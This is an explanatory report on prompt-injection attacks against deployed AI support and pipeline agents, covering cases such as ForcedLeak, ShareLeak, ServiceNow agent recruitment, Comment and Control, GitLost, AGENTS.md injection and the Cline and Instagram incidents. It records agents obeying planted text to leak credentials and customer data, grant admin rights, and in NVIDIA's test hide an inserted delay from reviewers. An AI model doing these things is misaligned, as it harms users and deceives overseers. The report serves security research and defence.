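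ForcedLeak worked because Salesforce had left an expired domain on its list of web domains that its agents could connect to, and the researchers bought that domain for about $5. Salesforce closed this route by enforcing its list of trusted addresses and taking back control of the domain, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Critical Vulnerability in Salesforce AgentForce Exposed*. PipeLeak got around the fix by sending the data through the agent's own email tool, according to VentureBeat's *Microsoft patched a Copilot Studio prompt injection. The data exfiltrated anyway* (2026). Salesforce had blocked one way out, as Willison says vendors usually do, but it could hardly block email as well.

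Capsule found no limit on how much data an Agentforce agent would send. Its chief executive, Naor Paz, told VentureBeat that the agent "would just continue to leak all the CRM", meaning the customer database. That goes further than Zenity's single emails, although Capsule used a test set-up, not a company's real records.

In the ShareLeak tests, Microsoft's safety system flagged the request as suspicious, but the agent sent the data anyway. Data loss prevention software, which checks for private information leaving a company, was not triggered because the agent sent the email through an Outlook function it was authorised to use. Any support agent poses this difficulty, because stolen records are sent through the same function as legitimate replies.

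VentureBeat's article describes data theft during Capsule's tests of the flaw and mentions no attack that worked after Microsoft's patch. Its headline is easy to misread, though, and Claw Times, a news site, reported that the patch had failed to stop the theft.

Security companies often quote a score out of ten from CVSS, a standard scale for the severity of software flaws. ForcedLeak scored 9.4 and ShareLeak 7.5. STAR Labs' *CVE-2026-21520* (2026) reproduces Microsoft's reasoning for ShareLeak. An attacker needed no account and no action by a user, and Microsoft rated the effect on confidentiality as high and the effect on integrity as none. These ratings match the theft Capsule demonstrated. If a company had also given such an agent a tool for editing customer records, the same form could presumably have reached that tool, so the score is a poor guide to what injection could do to a particular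 customer's agent.

### Tickets that recruit stronger agents

Limiting each agent to a narrow task helps less if the agents can call on one another. Aaron Costello, who led security research at the software security company AppOmni, tested this in Now Assist, a set of AI agents made by ServiceNow. Companies use ServiceNow's software to track support requests as tickets.

Costello created a user who could file tickets but could not read anyone else's. As that user, he filed a ticket whose description contained instructions for any agent that read it. Then, as an administrator, he asked an agent that sorts and summarises tickets to deal with it. That agent could not edit records, but the planted text included a suggestion to look for other agents that could, and ServiceNow's software found one on the same team. The second agent copied the contents of a confidential ticket into the attacker's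 ticket, where the attacker could read them.

ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection was on throughout. The database's access rules also worked as intended, stopping the low-ranking user from opening the confidential ticket directly. They did not prevent the attack because a Now Assist agent runs by default with the privileges of the person who starts it, regardless of who wrote the text it reads. The agent therefore used the administrator's privileges to carry out the attacker's request, much as Hardy's compiler used its own authority to carry out its user's request.

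In this test, the attacker got the data from a record they were authorized to read, and no email left the company. People can easily overlook such records when they list the ways data can leave through an agent. In other tests, Costello got agents to make a malicious user an administrator and, where the system could send mail, to email private information to an outside address. Giving a malicious user administrator rights threatens integrity, and is probably worse than the theft of any single ticket.

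The attacker needs an account that can file tickets, which suggests an employee or a registered customer. The barrier is lower where a company automatically turns incoming emails into tickets. The ticket-sorting agent's own tools look almost harmless, but it can also act through any agent it can recruit. AppOmni warns that companies often don't realise their agents belong to the same team.

### Taking the customer's word for it

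Some of these attacks needed little or no deception. In *Microsoft Copilot Studio Security Risk* (2025), Tenable, another security company, built a travel-booking agent with Copilot Studio and gave it invented customers and credit card numbers. It let customers book a trip, ask for a summary or change a reservation.

Tenable wrote restrictive instructions for the agent, which at first refused to list its tools but gave the full list when the request was reworded. Tenable then made a plain request for reservations 23 to 25 and received the card details attached to each. It had chosen a lookup tool that returns one record at a time, expecting this to limit each user to one reservation, but the agent used the tool three times. Even with a one-record limit, a user could have seen someone else's reservation, because the agent accepted a reservation number as proof of ownership and the numbers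 were sequential.

The researchers next got the agent to change the price of a trip from $1,000 to $0. Customers had to be able to edit their travel dates, and the tool that edited dates could also edit the price. Tenable calls this step a prompt injection, but the tool would have been unsafe however the model behaved. Tenable's recommendations include limiting an agent's write access to particular fields, which would have prevented the price change.

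Tenable designed the agent it broke, and an experienced developer would have tied each lookup to the customer's login. The demonstration is therefore weaker evidence about well-built agents than about agents built by people with no security training, whom Copilot Studio is meant to attract. If a security company could plausibly expect "get item" to fetch only one item, a manager at a travel firm could too.

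Checking identity in software helps only if the check is sound. Costello also found a flaw in ServiceNow that let an attacker act as another user. Costello's *BodySnatcher (CVE-2025-12420)* classes it as broken authentication. AdExchanger's *How Agentic AI Can Break In The Real World* says knowing the victim's email address was enough, but destinationCRM's *AI in CRM*, by AppOmni's marketing director, says the attacker also needed a shared digital key that never changed. With both, an outsider could give the AI orders as a supervisor, without a password or a second login code.

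The model could not detect the impersonation because the surrounding software marked the impostor as legitimate. A filter for malicious prompts would also have missed it, just as it would miss the polite request for a new email address. Outside researchers' tests, attackers took over real Instagram accounts through Meta's support assistant in 2026 (Krebs on Security, 2026).

### The company's address as an asset

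An attacker may want to use a support agent's email function even if the agent has no access to private information. Inti De Ceukelaire presented research on customer-service chatbots at DEF CON 34, a 2026 hacker conference. Intigriti's *Hacking AI customer service agents* describes one of his examples, which relies on a common chatbot feature that emails a transcript of the whole conversation.

A chat transcript contains what the visitor typed and what the chatbot answered, so the visitor can influence nearly all of it. If the visitor can also choose who the transcript is emailed to, they can write to anyone through the company's own mail system. De Ceukelaire used this feature to trick an agent into writing and sending phishing emails from the company's genuine address.

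Older chatbots without a language model also offer transcripts, and the same trick might work on some of them. A language model makes the trick more useful to an attacker, who can try to get the model to write the deceptive text as the company's own reply, in its usual tone, rather than leave it among the visitor's lines.

Neither a limit on customer records nor a check for stolen data would help, and the lethal trifecta does not cover the attack, because no private information leaves the company. Meta's Rule of Two covers it only if the company counts its mail system as sensitive, which further supports Ayzenberg's broad reading. A simple remedy is to send transcripts only to an address that the customer has already confirmed. The example support agent can send mail to any address, so it would be easy to use for this kind of fraud even with its database disconnected.

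### What the vendors said

Vendors have disagreed about whether such findings are faults in their products. Microsoft treated both Zenity's attack and ShareLeak as vulnerabilities. It confirmed ShareLeak on 5 December 2025, eleven days after Capsule found it, and patched it on 15 January 2026 without customers having to install anything. A week later it published an entry in the CVE list, the public catalogue of software flaws (MITRE, *Copilot Studio Information Disclosure Vulnerability*, 2026). Capsule called the entry "highly unusual" for a prompt injection in a platform for building agents.

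Salesforce acknowledged the PipeLeak injection but called the way data left the system "configuration-specific", since customers could require human approval before an agent acted. Paz objected that requiring approval for every operation leaves "just a human clicking through the agent's actions". His objection is reasonable for agents that handle thousands of messages, but it is overstated, because a company could require approval only when an agent emails customer records to an outside address. Capsule also sells automatic checks on agents' actions, which compete with human approval. After VentureBeat published its article, Salesforce said it had "remediated the specific scenario described" and, according to Claw Times, made approval the default for email actions.

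ServiceNow told Costello that its agents were working as designed. AdExchanger reports that the company revised its documentation and emailed customers about the risks of letting agents call on one another, but left the feature on by default. Costello told The Hacker News (2025) that the behaviour "isn't a bug in the AI" but follows from default settings, and he thinks customers should have to opt in.

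The argument is therefore mostly about default settings. ServiceNow automatically groups agents deployed to the same chat channel into one team, and marks every published agent as available to the others. Some defaults are more cautious. For instance, a setting that can force an agent to run all its tools unsupervised if one of them is unsupervised is off by default.

Salesforce and ServiceNow are right that the damage depends on what each customer connects. A vendor can't know which records a company considers private, or which outsiders its agent has to email. But the vendor chooses the default settings, and many customers will keep them. Microsoft's patch reached every Copilot Studio customer at once, whereas each ServiceNow customer has to divide its agents into separate teams or require supervision for the powerful tools. A flaw that a vendor classes as a configuration issue may also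 never get a CVE entry, so a company that relies on the CVE catalogue to find flaws could miss it.

### What a replica leaves unknown

Zenity never attacked McKinsey's own agent. It judged from Microsoft's promotional video that the agent accepted email from anyone, but McKinsey may have had filters or checks that such a video would not show. Sharbat insists that the work was "no theoretical exercise", which is fair about the platform, since Copilot Studio did send the data out, but this doesn't show that the same emails would have worked on McKinsey's agent.

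One success proves that an attack path exists, but not how often it works. Neither Zenity nor Tenable reports how many messages failed before one worked, or how often the successful message would work again, so the success rate could be one in two or one in two thousand. The demonstrations also don't show how many companies run agents that accept email from anyone and can send it to any address.

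No customer lost anything in the tests that used invented data, so those tests don't measure real harm. Microsoft's notice for ShareLeak listed the flaw as not exploited, which is mildly reassuring, but the listing can only reflect attacks that Microsoft knew about.

The published accounts also don't describe any security team watching for the attack and trying to stop it. A real company might notice a customer file going to an unfamiliar address, but Office 365 IT Pros' *Copilot Studio Agent Vulnerability to Prompt Injection*, an independent commentary on Zenity's work, casts doubt on this. Microsoft keeps records of what its agents do, but the author compares finding one malicious exchange among them to searching for a needle in a haystack. The ShareLeak tests suggest that even a correct alarm achieves little if the software still sends the message.

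The same author admits to being instinctively suspicious of security researchers' reports, because companies often exaggerate them to promote themselves. That suspicion is reasonable here, since AppOmni's article advertises its monitoring product and Capsule timed its disclosure to coincide with a $7 million funding announcement. But the vendors' confirmations deserve more weight than the researchers' headlines. Microsoft confirmed the behaviour that Zenity and Capsule reported, and ServiceNow confirmed Costello's account but denied that it described a fault.

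Researchers have good reason to prefer replicas because a successful test on a live agent could expose real customers. Penetration testers who examined Eurostar's public chatbot in 2025 found weaknesses but did not try to reach other users' conversations or personal data, according to City AM's *Eurostar’s new AI chatbot left customers exposed*. Eurostar said that the chatbot had no access to other systems and that no sensitive customer data was at risk. The agents that did give away whole customer files were ones that researchers had built themselves.

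## Researchers' demonstrations against pipeline agents

Pipeline agents are easier to test realistically than support agents. An open-source project's workflow files are public, so a researcher can read what starts the agent, which tools it has and which secrets it receives, then copy the setup into a private repository. Zenity had to email its target to get this kind of information. Attackers can read the workflow files too, and Microsoft points out that they can use them to choose how to get stolen data out.

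### PromptPwnd

In December 2025 the security company Aikido gave the name PromptPwnd to a weakness it had found in many workflows that include an AI agent. Daelman describes the usual sequence in *PromptPwnd*. A workflow copies an outsider's issue, pull request or commit message into the agent's prompt. The model treats part of that text as an instruction and follows it using the tools and credentials the project has given it, which leaks secrets or changes the repository.

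Aikido's main example was Google's repository for Gemini CLI, an open-source coding agent. A workflow there used a Gemini model to sort new issues. The agent had a key for the model, a Google Cloud access token, and a repository token that could write to issues and pull requests. Google had limited its shell access to four commands, which could print text and view, edit or comment on an issue.

The agent's four commands were still enough to leak credentials. The researchers filed an issue containing planted instructions, and the agent edited the issue's text to show the model key and the repository token. According to Daelman, the cloud token could have leaked in the same way. Three of the four commands look like the minimum for an agent that handles issues, but anyone can read what the agent writes in a public repository's issues.

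Aikido tested a private copy of the repository with test credentials, so it never held a working Google token. Because the copy contained Google's actual workflow, the test is better evidence about the real system than Zenity's replica was about McKinsey's. Google fixed the problem within four days of the report.

Daelman found the same pattern in workflows built on Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. By default, both products run only for users with write permission on the repository, but the owner can turn this restriction off. When Aikido did so for Claude Code, an attacker who could start the workflow could "almost always" obtain a privileged repository token. This was true even if the workflow kept the attacker's text out of the prompt and Claude fetched it with its own tools. The attack on Codex also required a second unsafe setting.

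Daelman gives no count of attempts, so "almost always" is an impression. Aikido had also confirmed exploits for only some of the workflows it flagged, and some of those required a collaborator's permissions.

### Comment and Control

In April 2026 the security engineer Aonan Guan published a similar attack, called Comment and Control, on agents from three vendors. He had found it in Anthropic's agent, then tested the others with Zhengyu Liu and Gavin Zhong of Johns Hopkins University. The name plays on "command and control", the security term for the server through which an attacker directs hijacked machines. Guan needed no such server because he wrote his instructions into GitHub, and the agents sent the credentials back through GitHub comments and commits.

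The details below come from Guan's own account, which ThreatCluster's *Comment And Control Prompt Injection Credential Theft Claude Code Gemini Cli* (2026) reproduces.

| | Claude Code Security Review (Anthropic) | Gemini CLI Action (Google) | Copilot Agent (GitHub) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text the attacker wrote | The title of a pull request | The title of an issue and comments under it | The body of an issue, partly in a form GitHub does not display |
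| What starts the agent | The pull request | The issue or a comment | A person on the project assigns the issue to Copilot |
| Credentials that leaked | The Anthropic API key and the repository token | The Gemini API key | Four, including a GitHub token and a Copilot token |
| How they came back | A comment on the pull request; the run's log | A public comment on the issue | A file in a pull request that the agent opened |
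| Bounty | $100 | $1,337 | $500 |

Anthropic's agent, which reviews pull requests for security flaws, posted the stolen credentials as one of its findings. They also appeared in the workflow run's log. Guan considers the log the stealthier route because few people read it and an attacker could collect the credentials there without leaving anything in the discussion.

GitHub had protected Copilot with three runtime safeguards on top of the model's training and instructions, but they did not prevent the theft. Copilot was the only one of the three agents that needed a person's help, but that person saw an ordinary request because GitHub's page did not show the planted instructions. The employees in the Agentforce attacks were in much the same position.

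Anthropic rated its flaw critical, at 9.4 out of 10 on the CVSS scale, and paid the smallest bounty. It told Guan that the action "is not designed to be hardened against prompt injection", updated the documentation and blocked one command he had used. Google added warnings to the agent's standing instructions but left its tools unchanged, according to SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection*. Guan argues that blocking one command leaves others that do the same job, and instead recommends listing the few tools an agent may use. He is probably right, although he told SecurityWeek he had not attempted a full attack after Anthropic's fix.

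GitHub first closed Guan's report, saying that the behaviour was a known issue and that it could not reproduce the attack. After he sent more evidence, GitHub reopened the report and called the problem a "previously identified architectural limitation". Techzine's *AI agents on GitHub leak API keys via prompt injection* reports that GitHub had published plans in March for more narrowly scoped secrets and a firewall for outgoing traffic. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties, then kept quiet*, none of the three companies issued a public advisory or a CVE entry, so users of older versions might not know about the problem.

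Guan expects the pattern to apply to any agent that combines untrusted input with tools and secrets, including email agents. The comparison holds less well for the theft than for the injection. A support agent's harness can hold the database password and give the model only lookup results. An attacker who controls the model can then misuse the agent's access, but only through the agent and while the attack keeps working. A pipeline agent's shell often runs on the same machine as the harness and its credentials, so the attacker can steal the credential and use it elsewhere, without the limits that the agent's tools impose.

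### When GitHub withholds secrets

GitHub has a default that would stop some of these thefts. Outsiders usually propose a change by editing a fork, their own copy of the repository, and opening a pull request from it. GitHub Actions does not normally give secrets to workflows triggered by these pull requests. The reason predates AI agents. The workflow may build and test the outsider's code, which could read any secret on the machine.

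The default applies to the ordinary pull-request trigger. GitHub also offers a trigger called pull_request_target, which runs the workflow in the context of the main repository and can give it secrets. Guan notes that some repositories use it. An agent that calls a commercial model needs an API key, which the default withholds, so the agent can't review outsiders' pull requests. Maintainers who want those reviews therefore have a reason to choose the riskier trigger.

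Issues don't come from forks, so the default for forks doesn't protect an agent that sorts issues. Google's issue workflow had access to its three credentials when it received a stranger's text. The example pipeline agent also reads issues, so its API key is equally exposed.

### Deciding who may start the agent

If an agent has to hold secrets, its maker can at least restrict who starts it. Anthropic's GitHub Action for Claude Code does this by checking whether the account that triggered an event can write to the repository. RyotaK (2026), a researcher at GMO Flatt Security, explains in *Poisoning Claude Code* that this check let through every GitHub App, a type of account that belongs to software, regardless of the app's permissions.

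Anyone can create a GitHub App and use it to open an issue on a public repository, even if the repository's administrators haven't installed the app. The action had two modes, and only one of them also checked that the account belonged to a human.

In the other mode, an attacker's issue could reach an agent that its owner believed only trusted colleagues could start. RyotaK showed that the agent could then reveal the credentials the workflow uses to prove its identity. Anyone with those credentials could obtain a token with write access to the repository's code, issues, pull requests and workflow files.

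Anthropic used a workflow of this kind in the repository that holds the action's own source code. An attacker could therefore have altered the code that other projects run when they use the action. RyotaK says this would have compromised every such project, which is a slight exaggeration because a project can pin the action to an exact version. RyotaK made a test commit to prove the access and reported the flaw on 12 January 2026. Anthropic fixed it four days later.

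Even without the gap, Anthropic's example workflow for sorting issues let any GitHub user start the agent, and many projects copied the workflow. The documentation called this setting risky and advised using it only with very limited permissions, such as the right to label issues.

RyotaK objects that a token that can label issues can also edit them. An attacker could steal such a token from the issue-sorting agent, wait for a maintainer to write an issue asking Claude for help, and change the maintainer's text before the second, more powerful agent reads it. The permission check would still pass because a maintainer opened the issue. Anthropic has since made the action ignore issues and comments edited after the run has started.

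A maintainer who reviewed either workflow separately could easily miss this, because the first can only access issues and the second responds only to trusted people. The danger is that the second workflow relies on something the first can write, as Cline's nightly release workflow relied on its cache. According to RyotaK, attackers were exploiting variants of these configuration mistakes before the article appeared, including at Cline in February.

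Anthropic paid RyotaK a total of $4,800 and rated the flaws 7.8, lower than the 9.4 it gave to the credential theft in Guan's attack, although RyotaK's route led to code that other projects run. The two scores may be based on different versions of the scale. Even so, a maintainer who ranked the flaws by score would probably fix them in the wrong order.

### GitLost and private repositories

A pipeline agent can leak valuable data without exposing any credential. Noma Security, the company behind ForcedLeak, showed this in July 2026 with GitLost, an attack on GitHub Agentic Workflows. This new feature lets a project describe an agent's task in plain text and run it through GitHub Actions.

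InfoQ's *Indirect Prompt Injection Exploits GitHub's AI Agent to Leak Private Repository Data* (2026) describes a vulnerable workflow that ran when somebody assigned an issue. The agent read the issue's title and body and posted a comment in reply. It could also read the organisation's other repositories, including private ones. Noma's researchers filed an issue that looked like a routine request in a public repository, and the agent copied the contents of a private repository into a public comment.

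GitLost meets all three of Willison's conditions. Strangers' issues are the untrusted content, the private repositories are the data, and the comment is the means of sending the data out. The agent did not need a shell, but it did need unusually broad read permission. The example pipeline agent could not leak another repository this way, because its token covers only its own repository. A company might still have a sensible reason to grant wider access, for example if the cause of a publicly reported bug lies in private code.

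Reports of GitLost differed over who was at fault. SiliconANGLE's *‘GitLost’ vulnerability let GitHub’s AI workflows leak private repositories* (2026) called it a critical vulnerability in GitHub's feature, whereas Expert Insights' *Researchers Trick Misconfigured GitHub AI Agent Into Leaking a Private Repo* (2026) blamed a misconfigured workflow. According to The Next Web's *GitLost*, the researchers say that no change to the code can fix the problem. That is a fair description of the injection, but owners can prevent the leak simply by not letting an agent that answers strangers in public read private repositories. They do lose a useful feature by restricting the agent this way.

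Willison's *GitHub MCP Exploited* describes a similar earlier attack. In May 2025, Marco Milanta and Luca Beurer-Kellner planted an issue in a public repository and got an agent to reveal private information about its user through GitHub's official connector. A little over a year later, an attack using the same combination of access worked on a product that GitHub had designed to run automatically.

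### Repairs that left another route

At the Black Hat security conference in August 2026, Elad Meged of Novee Security presented attacks on Claude Code, Gemini CLI and Codex. *Researcher Finds Same Trust Flaw Across Claude Code, Gemini CLI, And Codex* (Witts, 2026) reports that Meged tested each vendor's agent against the vendor's own repository in its default configuration, so the vendors cannot use the usual defence that a careless customer chose the settings. *Black Hat 2026* (Underhill, 2026) reports that the attacks could begin with a single GitHub issue.

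Meged found three flaws in Claude Code's GitHub Action, the second and third after Anthropic had fixed the one before. The first let him run his own code despite 23 checks on commands, because a program interpreted part of an approved command differently than the checks did. After Anthropic removed the agent's shell, he stole secrets through commands that only read files and that the agent could use without approval. In the last version, he sent the information out through the public download counters on Hugging Face, a website that hosts AI models.

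A download counter can be an outbound channel, though few people would list it as one. If an agent can make a public number change, somebody watching that number can learn something from it. The count of leak paths in an earlier section assumes that the owner knows all the channels, which is doubtful for an agent with network access.

Microsoft's threat intelligence team had found a related gap in April 2026. Anthropic had isolated the shell and removed secrets from its environment, but the file-reading tool ran outside that protection. In a laboratory test, a planted instruction led the agent to read and disclose its own API key. Anthropic blocked the route six days after Microsoft reported it.

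Microsoft first had a leading AI model probe the action without seeing how it worked. Automated testing found nothing useful, though it ran for only an hour. The team then gave the model the source code, which was publicly available but in places deliberately hard to read, and found the flaw by directing the model and testing its suggestions.

Meged found a similar weakness in Gemini CLI, where Google had removed secrets from one process but left them readable in another. Google gave the flaw the maximum CVSS score of 10 and redesigned how the agent decides what to trust. According to SecurityBrief US, Google described the possible effect as "supply chain compromises".

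The vendors have patched all the flaws Meged found, according to Witts. Still, the repeated fixes suggest that it is hard to protect a secret on a machine where an attacker can influence the agent. RyotaK reports sending Anthropic about 50 separate ways to bypass Claude Code's permission system. A project can avoid much of this problem by keeping the secret off that machine, though the agent still needs some way to call its model.

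### Instruction files that carry an attack onward

Meged's attack on Codex relied on a file that persisted between runs. Coding agents commonly look in a repository for a file named AGENTS.md, which describes the project's conventions, and they treat it as coming from the owner. OpenAI's workflow ran Codex twice in the same workspace, with greater privileges the second time. The hostile text led Codex to write instructions into AGENTS.md during the first run, and the second run loaded the file as trusted guidance.

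Restarting the model with an empty context did not stop the attack, because the attack remained on disk, as it could in OpenClaw's memory files. OpenAI fixed this by splitting the workflow into isolated jobs that don't share a workspace.

An attacker can also change the instruction file without sending the agent a message. NVIDIA's *Mitigating Indirect AGENTS.md Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* describes an experiment in which the company's security testers built a small program that depended on a malicious library they had written. They then asked Codex to change the program's greeting. While Codex was building the program, the library detected the Codex environment and wrote a new AGENTS.md.

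Codex followed the file's instructions. It added a five-minute delay to the program and didn't mention the delay in its description of the change. It also added a code comment with an instruction for any AI summarising the pull request to leave the delay out. Codex had no internet access during the test, but the attack didn't require it because the changes left the environment through the pull request that Codex was supposed to produce.

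The delay is a harmless stand-in for something worse. Anyone who read the changed lines would have noticed the delay, but the attack targets reviewers who rely on the summary. Their number is unknown and probably grows as agents produce more code than people want to read.

OpenAI acknowledged NVIDIA's report but concluded that the attack did not significantly raise the risk beyond that of any compromised dependency. NVIDIA accepts the premise, since its library could already run code in the build environment before the agent read anything. It could have altered the source files directly or done damage inside the finished program.

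OpenAI's reply is convincing about access but less so about concealment. A project can remove a malicious library once somebody notices the problem. In NVIDIA's test, however, the hostile code became part of the project's own source, so removing the library afterwards would not remove the delay. The code was also added under the name of an agent that the developer had asked for help, and the description of the change matched the request.

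### What the agent adds to older pipeline attacks

OpenAI's argument applies to more than dependencies. Most of what made these attacks serious was part of software pipelines before anyone added a language model. GitHub Actions already started workflows automatically when a stranger posted something, projects put credentials in the environment where the steps ran, and pipeline output reached other people's machines by design.

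Attacks on pipelines have also succeeded without involving an agent. Daelman's article appeared a week after Shai-Hulud 2.0, a self-spreading attack that stole secrets through infected software packages. The attackers began with credentials they had stolen from two projects, AsyncAPI and PostHog, by exploiting a weakness in GitHub Actions.

An agent lets ordinary text direct the pipeline, most easily through a shell like the one Cline's agent had. GitLost and the Gemini workflow, with its four permitted commands, show that a shell isn't necessary when another tool can both reach private data and publish it.

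In script injection, an older attack, an outsider's text runs as code. If a workflow inserts an issue title directly into a shell command, the shell runs any commands in the title. The standard precaution is to store the title in an environment variable, so that the shell handles it as text. Google's issue workflow did this, but Daelman points out that it had no effect on the prompt injection, because the agent's model still read the title.

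Even a workflow that only sorts issues can give attackers a way in if it runs an agent. A maintainer who knows the older attacks will be careful with workflows that build outsiders' code, but may pay little attention to this kind. Worty and Madder (2026), in *Backdooring the next release of Codex through GitHub Action pipeline exploit chaining*, report that they started with a prompt injection in the workflow that labels Codex's issues, then used a sandbox escape and a poisoned cache to gain control over the publishing of OpenAI's official npm package.

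Prompt injection is less reliable for an attacker than script injection, which succeeds every time the flawed line runs, because a model may ignore the planted text or refuse to follow it. These accounts, like those of the support-agent tests, don't include figures for how often that happened. Failed attempts on a public repository also leave issues that maintainers can see, although an attacker can avoid this by practising on a private copy, as Aikido did.

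The choice of agent seems to matter less than vendor announcements suggest. Researchers compromised products from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and GitHub, and the attacks that got furthest also exploited a writable cache, a token with excessive permissions or a shared workspace. A project that removes its agent but keeps those weaknesses is still open to older attacks that don't need an agent. If it keeps the agent but gives it no access to private data, valuable credentials or anything a later workflow will trust, a malicious issue can do little more than make the agent apply the wrong label.

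## Real attacks on deployed agents

By mid-2026, attackers had used both kinds of agent against real companies, so the evidence no longer came only from researchers' demonstrations. Attackers took over thousands of Instagram accounts through Meta's AI support assistant. Someone also published an unauthorised version of Cline's software, probably with a credential obtained through its issue-sorting agent. Nobody has shown publicly how that attacker got in, although many retellings treat the question as settled.

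### Instagram accounts for the asking

Meta announced its AI support assistant in December 2025 and said in March 2026 that it was extending the assistant to all Facebook and Instagram accounts. One part of the assistant, High Touch Support, helped people who were locked out of Instagram. They could ask it to send a password-reset link to their email address. According to The Decoder's *Hackers hijacked high-profile Instagram accounts by simply asking Meta's AI chatbot*, the assistant could also replace the email address on an account.

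Account recovery is an awkward job to give an agent because locked-out users can't log in to prove who they are. A shop can make customers log in before its agent handles their orders, but account recovery needs some other proof of identity, usually control of the email address already on file.

According to Meta's *Incident Notification* (2026), a letter to Nebraska's attorney general dated 5 June, the system should have rejected any email address that didn't match the account. Because of a bug, it sent the password reset link to whatever address the person supplied. That person could then set a new password and log in, unless the owner had turned on two-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity, such as a code from a phone.

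Attackers hijacked Instagram accounts through Meta's AI support assistant. They first used a VPN, which disguises where a connection comes from, to appear to be near the account's owner. Then they asked the assistant to link the account to their own email address, as Help Net Security's *Hackers used Meta's AI support system to hijack over 20,000 Instagram accounts* (2026) describes. They filmed themselves doing this and shared the videos on Telegram. Engadget's *Meta's AI support chatbot made it ridiculously easy for hackers* suggests that the assistant relied on location when deciding whom to help. Location is some evidence of identity, but not enough to justify handing over an account.

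The accounts taken in late May reportedly included those of the Obama White House, the cosmetics chain Sephora and the Chief Master Sergeant of the US Space Force. Meta confirmed the White House takeover but did not explain how it happened, so only timing and researchers' reports link it to the assistant. Other attackers wanted short usernames they could resell. The Decoder reports that two of the stolen names had a combined market value of more than $1 million.

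Meta later counted 20,225 affected accounts in a filing with Maine's attorney general. Both *Meta confirms thousands of Instagram accounts were hacked*, from this week in security, and The Decoder reported this number as a minimum. But in the Nebraska letter, Meta calls its count of 37 users in that state an upper bound, because some people who reset passwords through the tool may have been the real owners. The same uncertainty presumably applies to the total, so "up to about 20,000" is the safer reading.

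That reading depends on Meta being right about two-factor authentication. Engadget and The Decoder reported that the attack worked even on accounts that used it, but Meta's letter contradicts this. Meta's version is more likely to be correct, because Meta can see its own login records and the reporters relied mainly on outside researchers. But Meta counted only accounts without two-factor authentication, so its count is too low if the reporters were right.

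Accounts also differ on the dates. Meta told the attorney general that it discovered the flaw on 31 May and disabled the tool the same day, while The Decoder reports an emergency fix on the evening of 29 May. The Maine filing dates the first takeovers to about 17 April, roughly six weeks before either date. Engadget, citing 404 Media, reports that Telegram users had been discussing the method since March.

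Meta disabled the tool and cancelled the reset links it had issued through the faulty route. It made the owners of affected accounts prove their identity again and told them to choose new passwords. It also promised to repair the email check before bringing the tool back and to review similar recovery systems.

Meta could return an account this way, but by then an intruder could have read the direct messages, phone numbers and dates of birth in it. Meta said it did not know what information, if any, the intruders had seen.

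### Whether anyone tricked the model

The Decoder describes the Instagram attack as a textbook confused deputy attack and also, "at its core", as a prompt injection. Meta denies that the assistant was at fault, saying in its letter that the tool "worked properly and functioned as intended" and that the bug was in a separate part of the code.

The case for calling it an authorisation failure is much stronger. If Meta had used an ordinary web form with fields for a username and an email address, the same bug would have sent the same links to the same attackers. Even an assistant whose model was immune to injection would have passed the request on, because its job was to help locked-out users reset their passwords.

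This attack is nearly the same as the polite impostor's email to the example support agent. Meta plans to fix the email check, not the model.

Meta's defence of its tool is still too generous. Meta chose to let an assistant start password resets for people it could not identify, using an address they typed into a chat. An alert human clerk might have hesitated before sending the White House's reset link to an unfamiliar address. Clerks get fooled too, and a company shouldn't depend on their hesitation, but an assistant that answers immediately at any hour makes it much easier to repeat a successful trick thousands of times.

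Meta has not published the attackers' conversations, so some attackers may also have tried to manipulate the model. The Decoder relays a claim by the blog The CyberSec Guru that a second method was circulating, in which attackers used Facebook's recovery process and talked the assistant into a supposed development mode. This would be a prompt injection, but the blog is the only source for the claim.

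### How Cline's publishing tokens came within reach

Cline's agent had much less authority over its target. It could not push code or publish a release, but it shared a cache with the nightly release workflow, which could publish. Any run on the default branch could add files to that cache, even if its workflow did not need caching.

A run could not overwrite a file already in the cache, and Cline's issue workflow lacked permission to delete one. But GitHub discards old files when a cache grows too large, so an attacker could overfill the cache to remove the originals, then add altered copies.

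GitHub made these deletions only once a day until 20 November 2025, when it began making them as soon as a cache exceeded its limit. According to adnanthekhan, this let an attacker replace the files within a single run. Cline added its agent on 21 December, after the change had made its design much more dangerous.

The attack therefore began with an issue that led the agent to run the attacker's code, which replaced files in the cache. The attacker then only had to wait for the release workflow, which ran at about 2 a.m. UTC, to restore those files and expose the publishing tokens. Without any change to its own permissions, the agent could indirectly affect everyone who installed Cline.

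Adnan Khan reported this to Cline on 1 January 2026, through GitHub's private reporting system and by email. He wrote to a Cline developer a week later, then tried to reach the chief executive on X, and emailed again on 7 February. He received no useful reply. He published his findings on 9 February, and Cline removed the vulnerable workflows within 30 minutes.

Cline also began replacing its publishing credentials that day, but for npm it deleted the wrong token and left the exposed one active. Rizwan explains that staff saw no active tokens on a management page, which did not list the exposed one. On 10 February an anonymous correspondent told Khan that they had working Cline credentials. He passed this on, and Cline told him the next day that it had revoked every old token.

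At 3:26 a.m. Pacific time on 17 February, someone used the still-valid token to publish version 2.3.0 of Cline's command-line tool. Cline had removed the agent eight days earlier, but that did not revoke the token, which had already leaked.

### What is known about Cline's attacker

Khan demonstrated only the first part of the route. He copied Cline's repository, with one small change to log more detail, and planted an instruction in an issue title. Claude Opus 4.5 ran his code in every attempt, although he doesn't say how many he made. For the later steps, he relied on Cline's workflow files and on a cache-poisoning tool he had written and used successfully on other projects. He denies openly testing the attack on Cline's own repository, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1680*.

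Cline has confirmed that the weakness existed, that the route through the cache was possible, and that an unauthorised person published the package with a compromised npm token. But in the post-mortem, Rizwan describes what an attacker "could" have done to get from the issue to the token, without saying that this attacker did it.

There is decent evidence that somebody poisoned the cache. Between 31 January and 3 February, several nightly release runs failed in an unusual way, which Khan recognised as a sign of his own publicly available tool. At least one restored cache seems to have lacked the packages it should have contained. The failures came before Khan published the weakness, so whoever caused them had either found it independently or heard about it.

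Nobody has shown that the intruder entered through the agent. Khan calls it the most obvious path but says the first step is unclear, and neither he nor Rizwan names an issue that started the attack. Snyk's *How “Clinejection” Turned an AI Bot into a Supply Chain Attack* (2026) nevertheless states as fact that the attacker exploited the same flaw. Khan's presumption is reasonable, since an outsider needed some way to run code on the default branch and the agent offered an easy one. However, the person who published the package may not be the person who poisoned the cache.

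### The figure of 4,000 machines

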